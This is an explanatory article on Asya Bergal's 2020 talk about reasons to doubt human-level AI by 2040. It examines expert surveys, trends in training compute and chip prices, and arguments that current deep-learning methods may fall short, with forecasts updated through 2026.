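# Asya Bergal's 2020 talk on reasons to think human-level AI soon is unlikely

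## What did Bergal ask in 2020, and do expert surveys answer it?

Asya Bergal gave the talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* in 2020 at EAGx Virtual, an online conference for people in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Bergal was then a researcher at AI Impacts, a small group in Berkeley that studies how AI might develop, but she spoke for herself, not the group. She talked for about 20 minutes and then took questions. An edited transcript is on the movement's online forum.

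Human-level AI means AI that performs comparably to humans across tasks. AI Impacts usually uses the term more strictly, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will arrive, ideally given as a probability for each year instead of a single date.

Bergal asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, by 2040, is below 5%. She picked a low threshold because people who care about the long-term future would plan differently if they could rule out an early arrival. Her question is therefore about the early tail of a forecast more than its middle. Someone who expects human-level AI in the 2060s may still see a one in six chance of it arriving by 2040, and would then answer no.

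Bergal spent the talk testing three reasons she had heard people give for answering yes. The first is that experts doubt human-level AI will come soon. She found this unclear, even for researchers with long careers. The second is that computing power will run out first. She guessed that its growth would slow over the 20 years, but she wasn't sure this would slow AI progress much. The third is that current methods, chiefly deep learning (training large neural networks on data), cannot reach human level. She saw no strong evidence for or against this.

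She did not answer the 5% question. She told the audience early on that she wouldn't, partly because her views on it "vary wildly" as she collected new evidence, and she hoped to reach a more stable opinion later. The talk's title makes it easy to misread. According to an AI-generated abstract on the researcher Pablo Stafforini's website, she "claims" that human-level AI within 20 years is "fairly unlikely" because of the three reasons. She made no such claim. She examined the three reasons and found none of them decisive.

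### Tasks and occupations

Bergal's main evidence on expert opinion came from a survey of machine learning researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues ran in 2016. Its central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports on later rounds of the survey, says HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge whether this is feasible, not whether it has been adopted, and ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

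The combined answers of 2016 gave even odds of HLMI by 2061. The curve starts rising long before its midpoint, and Bergal read off a chance above 5% at the 20-year mark. In an older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Taken at face value, the experts' answer to Bergal's question was no.

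She was reluctant to take it at face value, because the researchers gave very different dates when the question concerned jobs. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For that, the 2016 respondents gave even odds only by 2136. The gap has persisted in every round since, as the figures from Grace and colleagues show:

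| Survey round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the difference. It may be purely a framing effect, but the two questions also came in different contexts. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who forecast FAOL had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate could easily have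 led them to give later dates.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and estimated the number of years. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed periods put it 34 years away. The 2016 answers differed in the same direction. Bergal's question fixes a period of 20 years and asks for a probability, which is the form that produces later dates.

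Her conclusion was that nobody quite knows what to do with such surveys, and that they probably deserve little weight.

### Extrapolating from past progress

Bergal was more interested in surveys that ask researchers about something they have watched happen: how far their own field has come. Fractional-progress extrapolation takes the share of the way to human level that a field has covered in a given time, and projects the rest at the same average rate. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, of which Bergal was the primary author, applies it to two sets of answers. The calculation is:

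years left from 2020 = (years in field ÷ fraction covered) − years in field − years since the question was asked

The fraction measures progress from the state of the field when the respondent joined it to human-level performance at that field's tasks. Dividing the years by the fraction gives the total time this progress would take at a constant rate. The two subtractions remove the years already elapsed and move the starting point to 2020.

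The economist Robin Hanson suggested the method and informally asked about 15 AI experts between 2012 and 2017, all with at least 20 years in their subfields. Their answers mostly fell between 5% and 10%. Take an expert who said 5% in 2012. Twenty years divided by 0.05 is 400 years; subtract the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020, and 372 remain. An expert who said 10% comes out at 200 − 20 − 8 = 172 years. Those two answers sound much alike, yet they land two centuries apart, because a small fraction in the denominator magnifies every difference. (In the talk Bergal translated the whole range of 5–10% as 300 to 400 years, which fits only its lower end.)

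The 2016 survey included the same sort of question, without Hanson's restriction to veterans. AI Impacts got these medians:

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
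| 2016 survey, under 10 years in field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The overall figure of 36 years implies 2056, the same year as the direct forecast from 2016, when the median respondent gave 40 years until even odds of HLMI. This agreement is less reassuring when the answers are split by experience. Newcomers' answers imply a date in the 2040s, veterans' answers imply one in the next century, and the answers of Hanson's veterans imply one more than two centuries after that.

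The estimate also comes from only eight people, so one or two different respondents could have moved it by decades. Bergal told her audience that the 2016 veterans put progress at 20% or 30%, but an answer of 20% from someone with exactly 20 years in the field gives an estimate of 76 years, about half the reported median of 142. The same answer gives 142 years only for someone with a career of about 36 years.

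Bergal reconciled the surveys by pointing out that if AI progress was slow for a long time and then sped up, a researcher's forecast will depend on how far back they remember. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in 15 slow years, then another 15% in the next five. Two researchers can agree on this history and still make different forecasts. One who was present throughout has seen 20% in 20 years and extrapolates to 80 more years. One who arrived for the last five years saw the field cover 15 of the 95 points that remained, or about 16%, and extrapolates to 27 more years.

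The respondents' own reports support this account. In 2016, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 10% said it had been faster in the first half. Of the nine experts who answered Hanson on this point, four saw acceleration and two saw a slowdown. The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, which most respondents to the 2016 survey did not believe in. If the acceleration continues, the formula gives dates that are too late. However, AI Impacts also raised the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. The boom could also end, in which case longer experience in the field would be the better guide.

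Later survey answers fit accelerating progress better than steady progress. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the median projection was 19 years, or 2042. Under steady progress, the date should have stayed near 2056. The two surveys aren't fully comparable, because the 2023 one drew on more publication venues and may have included people with a different mix of careers, but the date moved in the direction Bergal's explanation predicts.

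The formula also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts recognized that this could be wrong in either direction. People might call a system human-level once a handful of subfields had reached that level, or some necessary subfield might not exist yet. The definition of HLMI is stricter still because it requires every task, so the slowest subfield should set the date. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do, but researchers who named the whole field gave answers that implied 32 years, while those who named something narrower, such as robotics, gave answers that implied 44.

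Even a perfect extrapolation would not answer the 5% question, because it gives one date per respondent and no probabilities. Bergal drew a more modest conclusion from the results, which was that they don't support the claim that experienced researchers rule out human-level AI soon, because she could not find a settled view among those researchers.

### Forecasts since the talk

AI Impacts ran its largest survey in October 2023, three years after the talk. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

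The early part of the curve matters more for Bergal's 5% question. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. Both dates fall before 2040, so the answers to both questions imply a chance above 5% by then, even though their midpoints are 69 years apart.

To get those early percentages, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine thought it impossible, the average would be 10%. Individual answers varied widely, so the combined forecast can be above 5% even if a typical researcher's is not. AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how best to analyse such survey forecasts.

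Grace led another round of the survey in 2024, but late in 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written early in 2026, treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2023 respondents answered before most of the progress that now drives the debate.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys people more often than the earlier projects did. It puts repeated questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave. A dispute soon arose over the wording of an early question, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of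 panelists would, at that date, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is a different quantity. A panelist might see a 60% chance of progress so rapid that everybody will vote "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. The question doesn't make clear whether that panelist should write 60 or 100, and readers can't tell from the published average which way panelists interpreted it. The institute changed the report to match the question. Some critics also thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious for a minimum, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A co-author replied that "best matching"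 covers slower outcomes too, and that other readers thought the slow scenario had already come true. The eighth wave asked panelists directly about timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly another name for human-level AI).

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario "AI 2027", gives much shorter forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to HLMI, but the group also describes it as the automation of all white-collar work, whereas HLMI includes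 manual jobs such as wiring a house and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

This is the judgement of six authors, and it has changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed. The timelines changed in November, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. The group calculates that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.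 The group accepts that its model was wrong and has not established why. Bergal withheld an answer in 2020 because each new piece of evidence changed her view a lot, and that reason applies to this group with some force.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, collects similar revisions from the same weeks, as well as the views of quite a few sceptics. Among those who revised their views is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Opinion may also depend on where a researcher works. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

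Recent track records help somewhat in choosing among these groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. If the experts' bias carries over to longer horizons, the chance of human-level AI by 2040 is higher than their surveys suggest.

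Accuracy in short-range forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as people who expected it later. A person can foresee rapid gains on benchmarks and still hold long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level ability. Short-range accuracy cannot show whether they are right about that.

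### How far to trust the surveys

Grace defends the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), mostly by addressing who responds. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to some 20,000 researchers, everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find. It offered payment and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have little to react to. About 15% took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The skews the team could measure sometimes made the forecasts later, contrary to the usual suspicion. For example, people who had taken their first degree in Asia responded less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecasts earlier.

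All this makes it more likely that the results reflect what AI researchers think, but Grace concedes there are reasons to doubt that they can forecast AI. Their predictions change with the framing of the question, and they disagree so widely that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group as a whole may do better. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. She still thinks it is worth asking researchers because policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever happens to be deciding.

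Bergal held a similar but less enthusiastic view in 2020. When asked whether the survey should run every year, she liked the idea because she thought researchers' sense of how fast their field is moving was worth recording, even if we can't learn the true pace from it. She called expert opinion a reasonable place to start for someone who knows nothing about a field. But she doubted that "a random technical expert" had a more informed view than people who study the question, and she was more inclined to start with economic trends and computing power where she could analyse them directly.

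## Will growth in computing power run out before human-level AI?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Bergal called the future of training compute both the defining question for what progress to expect and the most tractable one.

Bergal starts with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the compute used to train well-known AI systems. Where a published paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it estimated the compute from the number of chips, the days of training and a guess at how busy the chips were. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two methods agreed to within about 7%. From 2012 on, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

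Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In the early years people trained on one to eight GPUs (graphics processing units, chips designed for computer graphics that also suit neural networks), but by 2018 they were using hundreds. Price performance, the amount of computing capacity a dollar buys, rose much more slowly. Bergal estimated that it grew 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2016, and 1.5-fold to threefold a year after that, when several companies began making chips specifically for deep learning.

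Spending can't keep multiplying like this for long. Bergal put the cost of the largest experiment of 2018 at around $10 million. If spending alone sustained the trend, the largest run would have to cost $115 million in 2019, $1.3 billion in 2020, $15 billion in 2021 and $175 billion in 2022. Her ceiling was $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, which she thought possible if governments became really interested in machine learning. The trend would pass that ceiling in 2023, when the largest run would cost $2 trillion.

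These inputs are rough, but errors in them barely change the result. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that each run's share of that cost was much lower. If $10 million is ten times too high, the trend hits the ceiling less than a year later. OpenAI also thought absolute limits were far away, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, but at 11.5-fold annual growth, $10 million becomes $1 trillion in under five years.

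Price performance would have to make up the difference. If it tripled every year, which is the top of Bergal's range, spending would need to grow only 3.8-fold a year to keep compute on trend, and it would reach $200 billion in 2025 instead of 2022. After that, compute could grow at most threefold a year.

Bergal doubted that even the threefold rate would last, because much of it came from specialisation. Hardware designers can remove what deep learning doesn't need and use the space for operations it does need, but the gains from doing so are limited. She described this as "rearranging the bits in the computer", with no fundamental advance. Once these gains ran out, she expected growth to fall back towards Moore's law, the older trend of about 1.4-fold a year. She didn't know how much specialisation would yield in total, or how quickly. She also thought more exotic hardware, such as optical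 computers or transistors stacked in three dimensions, could help before physical limits became the main constraint.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Bergal had already studied chip prices as the primary author of AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which tracks what GPUs sold for between 2011 and early 2020. (FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, a standard measure of chip speed.) The data are 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from the website Passmark. AI Impacts adjusted the prices for inflation and divided each by the chip's theoretical peak speed. It then removed the cheapest 5% in each short period, since these were often one-off bargains, and fitted an exponential curve through the cheapest chips that remained.

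The answer depends a lot on which operation you count. Single-precision arithmetic stores each number in 32 bits, and AI Impacts found that its price was falling tenfold about every 17 years. Half-precision arithmetic uses 16 bits, which is accurate enough for deep learning, and its price was falling tenfold about every 10 years. For half-precision fused multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step, the figure was about 5 years. Neural networks need enormous numbers of these operations, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had recently added special circuits for them.

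The gap between 17 years and 5 years fits what Bergal said about specialisation. AI Impacts suggested that half-precision arithmetic was partly "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, which can't continue indefinitely. The study has some weaknesses. It relies on one source of retail prices, while AI companies buy in bulk, and it uses chips' peak speed, which may differ from their speed on real work.

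Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that price performance doubled every 2.46 years, with no significant difference between single and half precision. It was sceptical of Bergal's fastest trend because it suspected that her method of following the cheapest chips left only nine data points, too few for confidence in the result.

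This is a fair objection to how sure anyone should have been in 2020. But more recent figures are closer to the nine-point estimate than to the 470-GPU one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page last updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

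Converted to yearly growth, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Period | Growth in price performance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, single precision | 2011–2020 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, half precision | 2015–2020 | 26% |
| AI Impacts, half-precision fused multiply-add | 2015–2020 | 58% |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, spending on AI chips | since 2023 | 49% |
| Threefold growth, the top of Bergal's range | 2016–2020 | 200% |

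The rows measure slightly different things, but none of the measured trends is close to threefold growth. Bergal's threefold figure favored the other side, and her conclusion still held.

Newer evidence on specialisation also comes from the MIT group of Neil Thompson, whose work Bergal recommended in her talk. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that half-precision speed doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while prices doubled about every five years. Together, these imply very roughly 40% more speed per dollar each year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every 3.3 years, so some of the extra speed is hard to use.

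Del Sozzo and colleagues think specialisation can keep improving performance "at least temporarily", but they are more doubtful about one popular form of it, storing numbers in fewer and fewer bits. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, which leaves few further halvings. Bergal had roughly this limit in mind, though it has taken longer to arrive than her talk might have suggested.

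### Compute growth since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over the six years since the talk, that rate multiplies compute about 16,000 times, whereas growth of 11.5-fold a year would have multiplied it about 2.3 million times.

Growth probably did slow, as Bergal guessed it would, but it's harder to say by how much because the two series cover different sets of models. OpenAI's included image classifiers, translation systems and game-playing programs, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero used the most computing power. Epoch AI's includes only language models that were among the five largest at the time. Some of the gap between 11.5 and 5 could come from this difference.

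Spending is still the main driver of growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips, that gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the observed growth in compute. But 3.5-fold growth takes much longer to reach a ceiling than the earlier 11.5-fold growth.

Spending is getting closer to the limit, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. That is the company's total, and it is a fifth of the $200 billion Bergal thought might be the limit for a single training run. But the total is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would pass $200 billion in late 2027, about five years after the date in Bergal's calculation.

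### Does slower growth in compute slow AI down?

This is the step that Bergal left open. She thought that better algorithms and steady investment might compensate if compute grew more slowly.

The record suggests that AI progress can speed up while compute grows more slowly than it did in the 2010s. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits straight lines through the models that held the top score when they came out. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the top score among conventional models rose by 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the top score overall has since risen by 14 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 on this scale, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.

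This doesn't mean that compute has stopped mattering. The index might have risen even faster if compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include, so some of the acceleration came from compute used after training. The index doesn't define a score for human-level AI, so a rise of 14 points a year doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive.

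Better algorithms are the other part of the explanation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast they improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain is about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about threefold, based on how fast the price of running open models fell after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

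The agreement between the three estimates is a bit less impressive than it looks, because one concerns the compute needed for training, another is derived from the price of use, and Amodei's is a guess. Still, threefold a year is a reasonable working number, and it is enough to roughly answer Bergal's question.

Compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so "effective compute", the compute needed to get the same result with the old algorithms, grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold increase therefore takes about 10 months. If spending on training stopped growing, only better chips would add compute, at about 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months. If each tenfold increase brings about the same amount of progress, AI would advance at a little over half its present speed.

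That is a substantial slowdown, but far from a halt. The calculation's main weakness is that it treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If chips became scarce, the threefold gain might shrink too, and AI progress would slow by more than half.

Falling prices also matter, because AI Impacts' strict definition of human-level AI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year just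 after a level of performance is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

These figures are prices, which can mislead. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it, which would exaggerate the early fall. In a comment on the piece, Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the decline may reflect a subsidy. The trend also describes how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, not how quickly new ones appear. Still, it makes less plausible the version of the compute worry in which human-level AI is possible but remains too expensive to use for decades.

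### What could still slow it down

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues, is a well-known case for pessimism. It argued that progress depended so heavily on computing power that continuing in the same way would become unaffordable, and that further progress would require much more efficient methods. Efficiency has improved a great deal since then, so continued progress doesn't refute the argument. But the argument now gives little reason to expect progress to halt unless efficiency stops improving.

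Other limits are more specific. One concerns how long a training run can usefully last. A company that starts a run commits itself to the algorithms and chips it has on that day, and a rival that waits can start with better ones. Suppose both must finish on the same date, and that algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run lasting *L* years then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to:

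*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks the earlier the run starts. Their product is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. Without that factor of 1.4, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would have to obtain the extra chips.

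Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why leading labs could find it difficult to keep increasing their computing power so quickly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips. Leading labs have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

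Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. This is three times the share in Bergal's ceiling, although her ceiling was for a single training run and this figure covers the whole industry. For the leading labs' computing power to keep growing fourfold a year once they have used up their headroom, investment would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

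Raising money doesn't seem to be the immediate problem, though that depends on investors continuing to expect useful products. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI reached this view in August 2026 after looking at Anthropic's expansion. Even if spending stopped growing, progress wouldn't stop at once. Epoch AI points out that the stock of chips would still grow for years, the chips would still improve, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

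When growth slows matters for the 5% question. Epoch AI thinks current trends could continue through 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year until then, and afterwards only as fast as price performance, at 49% a year, it would grow about 10 million-fold between 2020 and 2030 but only about 54-fold between 2030 and 2040. Most of the growth in Bergal's 20-year window would come in its first half. This slowdown would be a good reason to lower the odds for the late 2030s, but it would barely lower the odds for the next few years. To get the total below 5%, someone would also have to believe that the compute available by 2030 won't be enough.

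## Are current AI methods enough to reach human level?

Bergal's third reason for doubting that human-level AI will arrive soon is that current methods can't turn more computing power into human-level ability. She knew the arguments well from 2019, when she and her colleague Robert Long contributed research and writing to AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published reasons for pessimism.

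"Current methods" here means techniques that researchers already knew in 2019, with no "qualitatively new ideas" added. AI Impacts didn't define the term more precisely, though many of the works it cites deal with deep learning and with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. It gathered arguments from well-known critics and asked colleagues for more. It included an argument if it sounded plausible or if other researchers seemed to take it seriously, and it took no stance on which arguments were strong. It also cited works that support pessimism whether or not their authors had drawn that conclusion, so the researchers listed did not necessarily predict failure.

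AI Impacts left out claims that a machine might lack consciousness or some other inner feature, because a machine that performs like a human would transform the world either way. It also left out objections to the case for optimism, such as the claim that people exaggerate recent progress.

### The arguments on the list

The inside-view arguments are based on the specifics of current methods. Two of them come from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning. One is that intelligence relies on innate knowledge, which nobody can feasibly write by hand, teach to a machine or reproduce by artificial evolution. The other is the worry that reaching human level would take more data than people can generate or collect. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go over 196 million games, which *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) equates to nearly 45,000 years of human play.

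The other inside-view arguments concern capacities that human intelligence seems to need and deep learning seems to lack. Marcus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues all point to causal models, which let a person work out why something happened and what would change it. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised the problem of compositionality, the ability to build new meanings from known parts. Marcus adds abstract rules, as opposed to statistical patterns, and hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside clauses. He and Lake's group also doubted that networks could transfer lessons from one task to another. Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the roboticist Rodney Brooks point to common sense.

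Each of these arguments assumes that human-level AI requires a particular capacity and that current methods cannot produce it. AI Impacts points out that someone could reject either premise. Machines can sometimes do a task without the capacity humans use for it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which is not how any human plays chess. It is also hard to show that a method cannot produce something, because the failures of today's systems show only that nobody has made the method work yet.

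The outside-view arguments compare AI with similar cases. Brooks and the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan pointed to tasks that people set decades ago and still hadn't solved, such as handling objects with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. The philosopher David Chalmers noted that the pioneers of one AI method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed. Brooks also compared AI with slow fields. Physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein predicted in 1916, and Brooks thought human-level AI was harder and would take hundreds of years. These arguments depend a lot on the choice of comparison, though, since nuclear fission went from discovery to a working bomb in under seven years.

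### Fundamental and practical insufficiency

Bergal distinguished two ways current methods could fall short of human level. They could be fundamentally insufficient, meaning that no amount of effort would get them there, perhaps because neural networks cannot build causal models. Or they could be practically insufficient, meaning that they could get there in principle but the work is too difficult for anyone to finish. She didn't think she had the technical expertise to judge the arguments for fundamental insufficiency, though the evidence for them looked thin to her.

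The experts Bergal and her colleagues interviewed in 2019 disagreed widely. They don't represent the field, because AI Impacts chose people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, very tentatively guessed that there was a 50% chance of AGI within two decades. He put the chance of reaching it by then with roughly current techniques at 30–40%.

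Shah argued that a system trained on a huge variety of tasks would encounter little that was unlike its training data, which would avoid the usual objection that machine learning systems do badly on anything unfamiliar. Such a system should also learn the concepts that humans use, such as objects and causes, because these help with almost everything. In his view, evolution produced general intelligence by a comparable process. When Bergal pointed out that this assumed enough growth in computing power, Shah admitted that he had no good reasons for the assumption and said that perhaps he should lower his numbers. He would also expect human-level AI to take longer if evolution turned out to have built a lot of knowledge into the human brain, as Marcus argues.

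Adam Gleave, another Berkeley PhD student, was more doubtful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he gave a 10–20% chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to AGI, but didn't say by when. He saw serious roadblocks in memory, transfer between tasks, moving robots from simulation to the real world, and the amount of data systems needed. He also thought deep learning had slowed since 2012 and 2013. Davis was the most sceptical of the three. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years. He thought the field needed a major turnaround towards common sense and meaning, and then decades more work.

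Bergal's first practical worry was funding. AI progress needs steady investment, and investors need returns, so funding could dry up if neural networks automate a few easy tasks and then get stuck. Gleave likewise expected another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, if AI didn't start making people money. People usually cited self-driving cars as a warning, because the industry had promised them years earlier. Bergal also mentioned diminishing returns, which are common in science, but she found this argument hard to use because nobody knows when they will set in, and they might do so only after AI has passed human level.

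Much of the disagreement about practicality depends on whether AI automates most jobs before or after it becomes general. In one model, AI takes over jobs one at a time and reaches human level once it has taken over all of them. That suggests a long wait, since in 2020 AI had not automated even the most basic jobs. In the other model, researchers first build something general, roughly comparable to a human brain, which then takes over many jobs at once. In that case, general AI could be close even while most people's jobs seem unaffected.

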